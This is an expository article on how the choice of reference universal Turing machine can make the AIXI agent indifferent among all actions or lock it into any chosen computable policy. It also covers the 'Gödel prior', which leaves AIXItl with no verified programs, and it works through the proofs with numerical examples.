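# How the choice of universal Turing machine can make AIXI inert or make it follow any policy

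## What is AIXI, and where does the choice of universal machine enter?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act in a world it does not know. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and developed it in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The agent assumes only that some computer program could generate everything it will observe. It considers all such programs, gives short ones more weight than long ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. This calculation is incomputable, so no computer can run AIXI exactly. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) offers it as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate.

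A routine that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. Program length likewise depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program. AIXI's definition needs one of these machines as its reference but doesn't specify which. This looked like a detail for about fifteen years, until *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructed machines on which all actions look equally good to the agent, and others on which it follows a policy chosen in advance. The constructions are short but rely on exact definitions.

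### The loop of action and reward

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment then returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

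The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, and a history is consistent with π if every action in it is the one π gives. An environment, written ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. Both rules may depend on the whole history, whereas most practical work on reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant, as the position on a chessboard nearly does. A single early action may therefore affect the percepts forever, and an environment may contain traps that the agent can enter and never leave.

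Leike and Hutter assume throughout that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts. Together with discounting, these assumptions keep sums of rewards finite and guarantee that a best policy exists. Leike points out that the limit on rewards restricts little, because rescaling or shifting bounded rewards normally doesn't change which policies are best.

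An agent that runs forever could collect infinite total reward, so each time step t gets a discount weight γₜ ≥ 0, and these weights must have a finite sum. Γₜ is the sum of all weights from step t onwards. The most common scheme is geometric discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ for some γ below 1. If the weights are instead zero at every step after some step m, the agent has a finite lifetime m, and later rewards don't affect its choices.

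The value of a policy π in an environment ν is its expected discounted reward from the present step on, divided by Γₜ. The division keeps every value between 0 and 1: a policy that is sure of reward 1 at every step has value 1, and one that never gets any reward has value 0. One can compute value step by step. If h is the history before step t and a is the action π takes there, then

V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σ ν(e | h, a) · [γₜ r + Γₜ₊₁ V(π, ν | h a e)],

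where the sum runs over all percepts e and r is the reward in e. In words, the value now is a weighted average of the next reward and the value of what follows it.

Discounting also limits how much the distant future can matter. If two policies act identically for the first k steps, their values at the start differ by at most Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁ in any environment. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, this ratio is 0.9ᵏ, which first drops below 0.01 at k = 44. Controlling such an agent's first 44 actions therefore fixes its value in any given environment to within 0.01.

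### Which environments count

The members of AIXI's class of environments carry a forbidding name: lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures. The words are easier one at a time.

"Conditional" means that the environment takes the agent's actions as input and returns probabilities for percepts only. Leike finds the word confusing, since no conditional probability is involved, and prefers "contextual". "Chronological" means that a percept can't depend on later actions. In a "semimeasure", the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. A probability is "lower semicomputable" if some program can print a rising series of estimates that converges to it, even though nobody can tell how far any given estimate is from the true value.

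The halting problem rules out the more natural choice of admitting only environments whose probabilities a program can calculate exactly. Averaging over a class of environments by an effective procedure requires a list of them, and no procedure can separate the programs that produce percepts forever from those that eventually stop. The looser class avoids this problem by also counting programs that may stall as environments. The probability that such a program stalls is the amount by which its probabilities fall short of 1. This missing probability contributes nothing to the value formula above, so the agent values an environment that stops the same as one that gives reward 0 from then on. Leike and Hutter mention that one can interpret such an ending as the agent's death, but add that nothing depends on this interpretation and that semimeasures are mainly a technical trick.

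*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes an exact match between programs and environments, at least in the simpler case of sequences without actions. A monotone Turing machine reads its input tape and writes its output tape in one direction only, so it can never take back a symbol. When its input is a series of coin flips, the probabilities with which it prints the various strings form a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Every such semimeasure comes from some monotone machine in this way, apart from a technicality about the empty string, so a list of all these machines covers the whole class of semimeasures.

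In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter gives two reasons for excluding incomputable environments. He argues that allowing every environment leads at best to negative results, and that, from a computational point of view, an agent can only discover structure that a program can describe. Leike adds that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, so the restriction may exclude nothing that anyone will encounter.

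### The universal mixture, written two ways

A universal prior w assigns to every environment ν in the class a weight w(ν) greater than 0, and the weights sum to at most 1. The universal mixture, written ξ, is the average of all the environments with these weights:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The double bar separates the percepts from the actions that the environment took as input. When a program can approximate the weights from below, ξ itself belongs to the class. So one environment in the class behaves exactly like the weighted average of all of them, and others can imitate that average for any chosen number of steps before doing something else.

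The usual weights are w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment ν, the length in bits of the shortest program on the reference machine U that prints ν's number in the list. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify gets weight 1/1024, and every further bit halves the weight, so simpler environments get more weight, in line with Occam's razor. The sum stays below 1 because no valid program is the beginning of another. The weights depend on the choice of U because the length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it.

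The second definition skips the list. Give U the agent's actions on one tape and random bits on another, and ask with what probability it prints the percepts e₁…eₜ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs p for which the output U(p, a₁…aₜ) begins with e₁…eₜ, and |p| is the length of p. (One counts only minimal programs, so that a program and its own extensions do not count twice.) A program of 10 bits turns up in a stream of coin flips with probability 1/1024, so short programs again dominate.

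For a given U, the two formulas may give different numbers, but across all choices of U and weights they define the same family of mixtures. Wood and colleagues prove this in both directions, again for sequences without actions, and Leike and Hutter rely on the same result for agents. In one direction, every program for a universal machine splits into a codeword that names some machine Tᵢ and an input for Tᵢ, so a codeword of length ℓ gives Tᵢ the weight 2^(−ℓ). The other direction, which is used to build bad machines, starts with a list of positive weights that a program can approximate from below. We split each weight into powers of one half and give the corresponding environment one codeword for each power. A weight of 3/8, for example, becomes 1/4 + 1/8, so its environment gets one codeword of 2 bits and another of 3 bits. A standard theorem on codes guarantees enough codewords as long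 as the weights sum to at most 1. The machine that reads a codeword and then runs the machine it names is universal, and its random-program mixture has exactly the original weights.

So choosing the weights is equivalent to choosing the universal machine, which is why Leike and Hutter can state a result about Turing machines and prove it mostly by working with priors.

A universal prior must give every environment a positive weight, but that weight can be arbitrarily small. A prior that puts 99 per cent of its weight on one bizarre environment and spreads the last 1 per cent over all the others is still universal. It is also the natural prior of some universal machine, on which the bizarre environment has a very short program.

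### AIXI, and a lemma about mixing

AIXI is a policy that, after every history, has the highest possible value in a universal mixture ξ. The assumptions about rewards, discounting and finite choices ensure that such a policy exists. There may be several such policies, because two actions can tie for the best value, and the definition then allows either.

For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, Hutter defines AIXI in a one-line formula. The calculation works backwards from the last step to the present one, taking the best action at each step and averaging over the percepts that might follow it. The averages weight percepts by the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all programs q that would produce them on the machine U. U appears once in the formula, inside this sum. Hutter allows "any reasonable U" but does not define "reasonable".

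The agent learns only by reweighting environments. After a history h, the weight of an environment ν becomes w(ν) · ν(h)/ξ(h), so environments that predicted the percepts better than the average gain weight and the others lose it. This process starts from the prior w, and AIXI has no other way to correct a bad prior.

One small lemma in Leike and Hutter's paper does a great deal of work later. Take a universal mixture ξ whose weights a program can approximate from below, any environment ρ from the class, and two rational numbers q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 with q + q′ ≤ 1. Then

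ξ′ = q·ξ + q′·ρ

is again a universal mixture. The proof takes one line. Multiply all the old weights by q, and add q′ to the weight of ρ. Every weight is still positive, and the sum is at most q + q′, hence at most 1.

For example, let q = 1/10 and q′ = 9/10. An environment that had weight 1/4 under the old prior now has 1/40. If ρ had weight 1/1024, it now has slightly more than 9/10. Suppose the agent lives for a single step and can go left or right. Under ξ the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.3 for right, while in ρ it is 0 for left and 0.5 for right. Under the new mixture, the expected reward is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.08 for left and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.48 for right. AIXI therefore goes left on the old machine and right on the new one. The same construction can give any environment in the class 9/10 of the prior weight, or 999/1000, and the resulting agent still meets the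 definition of AIXI.

### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Algorithmic information theory has allowed the same free choice of universal machine since the 1960s, and the invariance theorem gives good reason not to worry about it there. For any two universal machines U and U′, there is a constant c such that, for every string x, the Kolmogorov complexities of x on the two machines differ by at most c. Because U′ is universal, some fixed string of bits, called a compiler, makes it behave like U. Putting the compiler in front of the shortest U-program for x gives a U′-program for x that is longer only by the compiler's length. The same argument works with the machines swapped, so c can be the larger of the two compiler lengths, which does not depend on x.

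The theorem also limits how many mistakes a sequence predictor can make. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction uses the same universal mixture without the actions. A predictor sees the first bits of a sequence and guesses that the next bit will be the one with the higher probability under the mixture. If a program p of |p| bits generates the sequence, the mixture gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−|p|), however far it runs. The predictor guesses wrong only when the mixture gives the true next bit a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the probability of the true sequence so far. Since that probability never falls below 2^(−|p|), the predictor makes at most |p| mistakes, even on an infinite sequence. If p is the shortest program that generates the sequence, |p| is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

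Changing the universal machine changes the bound on the predictor's mistakes. If the shortest program for a sequence has 100 bits on U, a predictor based on U makes at most 100 mistakes. If U′ needs a 1,000-bit compiler to run programs for U, a predictor based on U′ makes at most 1,100. Leike notes that the compiler can be so long that no guarantee about a finite stretch of time holds for every machine. But even with a terrible choice of machine, the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. A similar bound holds for sequences from a random source, but it limits the expected number of mistakes beyond those of a predictor that is given the true probabilities.

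The mixing trick from the example above is nearly harmless in this setting. Cutting all the old weights to a tenth lowers the mixture's probability for the true sequence by at most a factor of ten, which is a little more than three halvings. So the manipulation that reversed the agent's choice causes at most three extra mistakes for the predictor.

AIXI uses the universal machine only through ξ, and changing the machine changes ξ only within constant factors. It was therefore natural to expect that the constants would become negligible for the agent, as they do for the predictor. Early descriptions of the theory take this more or less for granted. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls AIXI "parameter-free" and a theory "without adjustable parameters", and sees strong arguments that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. By 2009 he was more guarded, writing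 that a parameterless model of an optimal agent would follow *if* the optimality theorems of induction and decision theory carried over, and conceding that AIXI is only "essentially" unique. He also noted that the theorems are hard to carry over because a chess player can lose the game by one bad move, whereas a forecaster does not change the weather.

Several theorems supported this hope. By 2005 Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal (no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one), that it is balanced Pareto optimal (no other policy gains more than it loses across environments, weighted by the prior), and that it learns to predict the rewards of the actions it actually takes. He had also proved that if some policy approaches the best achievable average reward in every environment of a narrower class, the same kind of agent defined over that class does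 too. These results hold for any positive prior weights, and therefore for any universal machine. But none of them is an invariance theorem for AIXI itself, and Leike and Hutter's first example, which needs only an agent with a finite lifetime, shows how badly AIXI can perform with some universal machines.

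## Which machines leave the agent with no basis for acting?

Suppose an agent lives for m steps and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which every policy is optimal for this agent, and they call the resulting prior the indifference prior. The machine scrambles the agent's actions before passing them to the programs that represent environments, and nothing the agent can experience in its lifetime lets it work around the scrambling.

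### A machine that scrambles actions

The scrambling uses XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. XORing a bit with 0 leaves it alone, and XORing it with 1 flips it. Start with any universal machine U. The new machine, U′, reads the first m bits of its program as a header s₁…sₘ and treats the remaining bits as a program p for U. It XORs each action with the header bit for that step and runs p on the results:

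U′(s₁…sₘp, a₁…aₜ) = U(p, (a₁ xor s₁)…(aₜ xor sₜ)).

For example, with m = 4 and the header 0110, the actions 1, 1, 0, 0 reach p as 1, 0, 1, 0. After step m, actions reach p unchanged. U′ is universal because a header of m zeros flips nothing, so U′ can run any program for U by adding m bits to it.

In the simplest case, m = 1, the agent acts once. Suppose some two-bit program for U gives reward 1 for action 1 and reward 0 for action 0. Its weight is 1/4, so on U it adds 1/4 to the expected reward of action 1 and nothing to that of action 0. On U′ this program has two three-bit versions. The one with header 0 still rewards action 1, while the one with header 1 flips the action first and so rewards action 0. Each version has weight 1/8, so each action gains 1/8 in expected reward. Every other program for U splits in the same way, so the two actions have exactly the same expected reward on U′.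 For example, if the agent expects 0.8 from one action and 0.3 from the other on U, it expects 0.55 from both on U′.

### Why the actions drop out of the sum

For a longer life, write a for the whole sequence of m actions, e for the m percepts and s for the header. The probability of e on the new machine is the total weight of the programs that print it:

ξ′(e ‖ a) = Σ 2^(−|p′|), over all p′ for which U′(p′, a) begins with e.

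Every such p′ consists of a header s and a program p, and its length is m + |p|. One can therefore sum over headers first and programs second:

ξ′(e ‖ a) = Σₛ Σₚ 2^(−m−|p|), over all s, and all p for which U(p, a xor s) begins with e.

Now keep a fixed and let s run through all 2ᵐ strings of m bits. The string a xor s then also runs through all 2ᵐ strings, hitting each exactly once, because XORing it with a again gives back s. The outer sum covers every string anyway, so replacing a xor s by s only changes the order of its terms:

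ξ′(e ‖ a) = Σₛ Σₚ 2^(−m−|p|), over all s, and all p for which U(p, s) begins with e.

The actions no longer appear on the right-hand side, so the agent expects the same percepts with the same probabilities for m steps, whatever it does. It gives no weight to later rewards. All policies therefore have equal value after every history.

The last line also shows that this common value is the average of the old mixture ξ(e ‖ s) over all action sequences s, which is the probability that an agent on the old machine would see e if it chose its actions by flipping coins. So every policy has the same value on U′ that coin-flipping has on U.

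### The header as a one-time pad

This construction is known in cryptography as a one-time pad. The sender XORs a secret message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key. Every possible ciphertext is then equally likely whatever the message was, and knowing one bit of the key doesn't help predict the next. On U′, the actions are the message and the header is the key.

The agent does learn something about the header as it acts. Let m = 2, and let p be a program for U that gives a reward equal to the action at each step. U′ has four versions of p, with headers 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and receives reward 1. This rules out headers 10 and 11, which would have given reward 0. The two remaining versions have the same weight, but 00 rewards action 1 at the next step and 01 rewards action 0.

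The same thing happens at every later step. If m = 100 and the reward has matched the action 99 times in a row, the agent still expects the same reward from both actions at step 100, because a header that continues the pattern and one that breaks it at that step have equal weight. The construction needs a separate header bit for each step, since one informative reward could reveal a single bit applied to every action and settle all the remaining steps.

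On most machines one would call natural, an environment that leaves actions alone has far more weight than one that flips them at a hundred arbitrary times, because a string of a hundred zeros has a very short description, whereas a typical string of a hundred bits has none much shorter than itself. U′ removes this difference by requiring all m header bits to be written out, so m zeros take up as much room as m random bits. Occam's razor therefore doesn't favour the header that continues the pattern. Every environment still has positive weight, and the agent can still learn regularities that have nothing to do with its actions, such as a light that goes on and off every ten steps. It may therefore become good at forecasting its percepts while still seeing no reason to prefer one action over another.

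Leike and Hutter note that the proof extends to more than two actions if one replaces XOR with addition in a cyclic group, where sums wrap around. With three actions, numbered 0 to 2, the machine adds a header digit to each action and subtracts 3 if the result exceeds 2. Each digit needs weight 1/3, which it can get from one codeword of each even length, since 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

### What an indifferent agent does

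When all actions tie, the agent's behaviour depends entirely on its tie-breaking rule. An agent that takes the lowest-numbered action will always choose 0, and one that flips a coin will act at random. An agent that copies the choices of AIXI on the old machine U will behave exactly as if it still used U. "Inert" therefore means that the agent has no preference between actions. It stays motionless only if doing nothing is one of its actions and the tie-breaking rule picks it.

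The theorem also concerns only the reward the agent expects. In its actual environment, one action may earn the full reward at every step and the other none, so the reward it receives depends on a tie-breaking rule that ignores reward. Under the dogmatic prior, by contrast, the agent strictly prefers one chosen policy, so a tie-breaking rule cannot change what it does.

Leike and Hutter regard U′ as unnatural because its shortest program has more than m bits. They also point out that U′ works only for the lifetime it was designed for, and that the theorem no longer holds if the agent lives longer on the same machine. However, the first m actions still drop out when the sum above is extended past step m, so a longer-lived agent is indifferent for its first m steps and has preferences only from step m + 1 onwards.

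This makes the finite-lifetime requirement a weaker safeguard than it sounds. For the earlier agent that lives forever with γ = 0.9, the first 44 actions settle its value to within 0.01. A 44-bit header turns all 44 into exact ties, so at the start no two policies differ in value by more than 0.01. The header can have any finite length, so the indifference can last for any finite number of steps. It cannot last forever, because any particular way of scrambling every action would then take infinitely many header bits. An environment in which actions matter at every step would have weight 0, and the prior would no longer be universal.

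Leike and Hutter compare this with prediction, where U′ does similar damage for a short time. Every sequence needs a program of more than m bits on U′, so the usual bound allows a predictor more than m mistakes and guarantees nothing about its first m guesses. For an agent that lives only m steps, that period is its whole lifetime.

### AIXItl and its proofs

Leike's thesis adds a machine that disables a different agent, AIXItl, by different means. Hutter designed AIXItl as a computable relative of AIXI, which is incomputable. An early form appears in his report *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). At every step, AIXItl runs programs of at most l bits for at most t units of time each and takes the action that the best program outputs. The time per step grows in proportion to t · 2ˡ, and 2ˡ is already about 10³⁰ for l = 100.

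Deciding which program is best is hard because the true value of a program's policy in the universal mixture is incomputable. Hutter solves this by having each program print a promised value along with its action. The promised value is an estimate of the reward the program's policy will collect from now on, and AIXItl follows the program with the highest one. Without a check, a program that acts badly but always prints the highest possible value would be chosen every time. AIXItl therefore uses only programs p for which it has a proof of the verification condition VA(p), which holds when the promised value of p is no higher than the true value of its policy at every step and after every possible history.

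Before its first action, AIXItl checks whether each string up to some length n is a proof of VA(p) for some program p, in a formal system that the designer has picked. It keeps the programs of length at most l that have such a proof. This takes time of the order n² · 2ⁿ. At each step, AIXItl then runs all the remaining programs, sets the promise of any program that exceeds its time limit to 0, and takes the action proposed by the program with the highest promise.

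Hutter proves that AIXItl's value estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose verification condition has a short enough proof. Normally there are many such programs. One that always outputs an estimate of 0 passes easily, since rewards are never negative. A more useful program approximates the best value from below for a fixed time and outputs the value it has reached. With enough time, these estimates come arbitrarily close to the best value. Hutter concedes, however, that some efficient programs may satisfy the condition but have no proof of it, or only a very long one.

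### The Gödel prior

Leike constructs a machine on which no program has such a proof. He uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, as the formal system. Let q be a program that lists the consequences of these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q runs forever. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that, by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. It therefore cannot prove that q runs forever.

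At step k, Leike's machine G first runs q for k steps. If q has halted by then, G prints a promised value of 2. Otherwise, G runs the given program as the ordinary machine U would. Since q never halts, G and U always give the same output, so G is universal, like U.

Now suppose, for the sake of argument, that q does halt at some point. From then on G prints a promise of 2 whichever program it is running. No policy has a value above 1, so every program violates its verification condition. Peano arithmetic is strong enough to prove this implication:

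if q halts, then VA(p) is false for every p.

The contrapositive is that if VA(p) holds for even one program p, then q never halts. A proof of VA(p) could therefore be extended in a few lines to a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The list of verified programs is therefore empty for all values of t, l and n. Even the program that always claims 0 cannot be verified, because there is no proof in Peano arithmetic that G will never print 2 instead.

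With no programs on its list, AIXItl has nothing to run and never acts, whereas AIXI with the indifference prior always takes some action. A programmer could supply a default action for an empty list, but AIXItl would then repeat that action forever.

AIXI itself is unaffected, because G and U give the same outputs and so yield the same universal mixture. Environments keep their weights, policies keep their values, and the same actions remain optimal. Every verification condition that was true on U is still true on G, but the proofs no longer exist. The name "Gödel prior" is therefore a little misleading, since the problem comes from how the machine is described to the proof system. Even a harmless machine such as U has this problem when it is written in the form of G.

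For any particular k, Peano arithmetic can prove that G and U agree at step k on every program, by following q for k steps. It cannot prove that they agree at all steps, and VA(p) is a statement about all steps. A version of AIXItl that checked each promise only when a program made it would probably avoid this problem. Hutter mentions programs that check their own promises step by step, but he treats them as a special case of the general condition, so AIXItl would still need a proof of VA(p) for each of them.

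A stronger formal system would solve the problem for this particular machine. The usual axioms of set theory, for instance, prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent and hence that q never halts. But Leike notes that his result extends to every formal system that cannot prove its own consistency. If AIXItl uses set theory, q can search for contradictions in set theory instead. Whichever such system the designer of AIXItl chooses, there is then a description of a universal machine for which it fails.

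Leike argues that AIXItl inherits all of AIXI's dependence on the universal machine and that its formal system is just "another point of failure". He also finds it "needlessly complicated", since there is a more direct way to approximate AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI is not limit computable, meaning that no program can print a series of guesses at its actions that always eventually settles on the right one. But such a program does exist if one accepts any policy whose value is within some small ε of the best, because the program no longer has to determine whether two values are exactly equal. Stopping it after a fixed amount of time gives a computable agent that does not rely on proofs.

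According to Leike, this agent approaches AIXI as its time limit grows, whereas AIXItl does not. Hutter had expected AIXItl to converge to AIXI "in some sense" as its limits on time, program length and proof length increase. The Gödel prior is a counterexample, because on G the list of programs stays empty however high those limits are. The simpler agent runs G without having to prove anything about it, so the search for a contradiction only slows it down somewhat. On the XOR machine it does no better than AIXI, because all policies there have the same true value. It takes whichever action happens to have the higher estimate when its time runs out.

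## How can a machine make AIXI follow any chosen policy?

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and considers only two environments. Both give a reward of 0.05 for each 0 until the agent first chooses 1. From then on, the reward at every step is 1 in one environment (heaven) and 0 in the other (hell). Always choosing 0 has value 0.05, while choosing 1 has a value equal to the probability the agent assigns to heaven. The agent therefore keeps choosing 0 if that probability is below 0.05.

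The choice of universal machine can easily make the program for the environment with hell five bits shorter than the program for the environment with heaven. Its weight is then 32 times as large, and the probability of heaven is 1/33, or about 0.03. The agent chooses 0, receives 0.05 and learns nothing about which environment it is in, because both give this reward for that action. After a million steps the odds are still 32 to 1. If the agent is actually in the environment with heaven, it never takes the single action that would lead to 20 times the reward.

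The agent's caution is sensible given its beliefs. Anyone who thought a button led to hell with probability 0.97 would not press it. But the agent's odds come from a programming language, and acting on them keeps it from ever collecting evidence about whether they are right.

AIXI would escape this trap because it considers every environment in its class. If action 0 actually gives a reward of 0.7, the first such reward rules out both of the environments above, and their weight shifts to others. To keep AIXI following the policy, the environment that punishes deviation must be consistent with everything the agent observes for as long as the agent follows the policy.

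Suppose we want an agent that types "I am stupid" at every step. We define an environment that produces percepts with the same probabilities as an ordinary universal mixture while the agent types this sentence, but gives reward 0 forever once it types anything else. We then put most of the prior weight on that environment. As long as the agent keeps typing the sentence, no percept can be evidence against that environment, whatever the real world is like. Leike and Hutter prove that this works for every computable policy. They call the resulting prior dogmatic, because fear of "hell" (reward 0 forever) makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

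### The theorem

Let π be any computable policy, let ξ be any universal mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below, and let ε be any number greater than 0. Then there is another universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. After every history h that is consistent with π and for which

V(π, ξ | h) > ε,

the action π(h) is the only optimal action under ξ′.

The policy π must be computable because the threatening environment must belong to AIXI's class, and a program that runs this environment must check at each step whether the agent has obeyed π. The history must be consistent with π because the threat applies only to an agent that has obeyed so far.

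The inequality means that the expected future reward of π under ξ, given the history, is still greater than ε. The machine's designer picks ε in advance and can make it as small as they like, so the condition can be very weak. Unlike the theorem about the indifference prior, this theorem requires no assumption about the agent's lifetime.

### The proof, step by step

The proof starts by defining the threatening environment, ν. While every action agrees with π, ν gives each sequence of percepts the same probability as ξ does. If the first departure from π comes at step k, then from step k onwards ν returns observation 0 and reward 0 with certainty. (Leike and Hutter assume that this pair is one of the possible percepts.)

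This environment belongs to AIXI's class because a program can approximate its probabilities from below. The program first computes the action π would take at each step and compares it with the agent's action. If they all match, the program approximates ξ on the whole history. If they first differ at step k, it approximates ξ on the part before step k and checks that only zeros follow.

Next, define the new mixture as

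ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

By the mixing lemma, ξ′ is again a universal mixture. The lemma requires rational weights, so if ε is irrational, we replace it with a slightly smaller rational number, which proves slightly more than the theorem claims. The two weights add up to (1 + ε)/2, which leaves some of the available weight unused. This doesn't affect the agent's choices, because they depend only on the ratio between the weights, 1 to ε.

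Now suppose the agent has followed π through some history h. Since ν copies ξ on this history, ν(h) = ξ(h). The updated weight of ν is therefore

½·ν(h) / (½·ν(h) + (ε/2)·ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε).

The history cancels out, so the weight of the threat does not depend on how long AIXI has followed the policy. The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), is on ξ.

The last step compares two actions. Let α be the action π takes after h, and let β be any other action. The value of a policy in a mixture is the average of its values in the parts, using the updated weights. If the agent takes α and goes on following π, it has the same value in both parts, because ν and ξ agree as long as it obeys:

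V(π, ξ′ | hα) = (1/(1 + ε))·V(π, ξ | h) + (ε/(1 + ε))·V(π, ξ | h) = V(π, ξ | h) > ε.

The best policy that begins with α is at least as good as this. If the agent takes β instead, the first part contributes nothing, because ν gives reward 0 forever. The second part contributes at most its whole weight, because no value exceeds 1:

best value after β ≤ (1/(1 + ε))·0 + (ε/(1 + ε))·1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

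So α is strictly better than every other action, and the proof is complete.

With ε = 0.05, the prior weights of ν and ξ are 0.5 and 0.025, and the updated weights are about 0.952 and 0.048. Suppose π has an expected value of 0.3 under ξ after the present history. Obeying π is then worth at least 0.3. Departing from it is worth at most 0.048, and only if the other action is certain under ξ to lead to heaven. If the other action has an expected value of 0.9 under ξ, departing is worth 0.043. AIXI with the old mixture ξ would depart, because 0.9 exceeds 0.3, but with ξ′ it obeys. Departing would need a value of 6.3 under ξ to match 0.3, and values cannot exceed 1.

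### A machine that carries the threat

Leike and Hutter define only the mixture and rely on the general equivalence between priors and universal machines for the existence of a corresponding machine. Such a machine is easy to describe, and the following one is an illustration with ε = 1/32.

The construction turns any universal machine U into a new machine U′, which reads a header and then treats the rest of its input as a program p for U. After the header 0, U′ runs p as U would while the actions agree with π. Once an action departs from π, U′ prints only observation 0 and reward 0 from then on. After the header 100000, U′ runs p exactly as U would. After any other header that begins with 1, U′ prints nothing.

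U′ is universal because it can run every program for U with six extra bits. The short header has weight 1/2 and the long one 1/64 (the weights 1/2 and ε/2 from the proof), so the punished version of each program has 32 times the weight of the unchanged version.

For example, let π be the policy of always choosing 0, and let p be a 10-bit program that gives a reward of 0.3 for action 0 and 0.9 for action 1. In the punished version of p, action 1 earns no reward and all later rewards are zero. On U′ this version has 11 bits and weight 1/2,048, while the unchanged version has 16 bits and weight 1/65,536.

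In most languages, adding a rule such as "if the agent ever departs from π, give it nothing from then on" would make a program longer. On U′ the rule is built into the machine, so a program that leaves it out is five bits longer than one that keeps it. When Occam's razor is applied using program length on U′, a world with this rule therefore counts as simpler than the same world without it.

### Each environment and its punishing copy

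Given how the machine works, we can also read the prior as giving every environment μ its own punishing copy, instead of one large threat that copies the whole mixture ξ. Each copy behaves like μ until the agent departs from π, then gives reward 0 forever. If μ had weight w(μ) in the old prior, its copy gets weight ½·w(μ), and μ itself keeps (ε/2)·w(μ).

Both descriptions give the same mixture. While the agent follows the policy, the average of all the copies is the average of all the originals, which is ξ. After it deviates, every copy returns the same zeros, so their average does too. This average is the environment ν from the proof.

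The paired form makes it easier to see what the agent can and can't learn. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, with equal weights in the old prior, and let ε = 0.05. The agent obeys π for a while and sees percepts that are 100 times as probable under A as under B. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, change as follows.

| Environment | Weight at the start | Weight after the evidence |
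|---|---|---|
| A, punishing copy | 0.476 | 0.943 |
| A, unchanged | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| B, punishing copy | 0.476 | 0.009 |
| B, unchanged | 0.024 | 0.0005 |

The agent has become almost certain that it lives in some version of A, so it can predict its percepts well. But within each pair the odds are still 20 to 1 in favour of punishment, because an environment and its copy give the same probability to everything an obedient agent can see.

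Pairing also works for smaller classes of environments. The proof above requires the class to contain a copy of the whole mixture, and a small class may contain nothing like it. With pairing, a punishing copy of each environment is enough. Leike and Hutter write that freely reweighting any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to the agent's actions can produce a dogmatic prior. They make an exception for classes of environments in which no mistake is permanent, which contain no punishing copies. Leike accordingly presents the negative results in his thesis as results about Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general, with AIXI as the main case.

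### When the agent breaks out

The agent departs from π only if a small chance of something better is worth more than the expected value of π under ξ. In the proof, departing is worth exactly ε/(1 + ε) times the highest expected value under ξ after the other action. If ε = 0.05 and that expected value is 0.8, departing is worth about 0.038, so the agent follows π as long as the expected value of π under ξ is higher than that. The theorem's threshold is higher, at 0.05, because it covers the extreme case in which the other action certainly leads to heaven.

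The condition concerns the expected future value under ξ, which can differ greatly from the reward the agent has already received. A chess program that is rewarded only for winning may receive 0 for 40 moves and still have good reason to expect a reward at the end. Conversely, an agent may have received reward 1 at every recent step while watching a countdown that, in its experience, is always followed by a long stretch without reward. Past rewards affect the decision only by changing ξ's predictions.

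Withholding all rewards is therefore a slow and uncertain way to make the agent stop following π. Suppose, for simplicity, that each reward is either 0 or 1 and that ξ predicts the rewards of π by Laplace's rule of succession. After n rewards of 0 and none of 1, the expected reward at every later step is 1/(n + 2). With ε = 0.05, this estimate falls below the theorem's threshold after 19 zeros. If the best alternative has an expected value of 0.8 under ξ, the agent still follows π after 24 zeros, when the estimate is 1/26, or about 0.0385. It may continue slightly longer, since following π once more could bring a reward and the agent can still deviate afterwards.

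With ε equal to one in a million, the same agent obeys through more than a million zeros in a row. A real universal mixture's estimate would probably fall below ε sooner than the estimate from Laplace's rule, because an endless run of zeros is a very simple pattern. But the zeros have to be nearly uninterrupted. If an equipment fault lets through a reward about once in a thousand steps, the estimate settles near 0.001, a thousand times ε, and the agent has no reason to depart from the policy.

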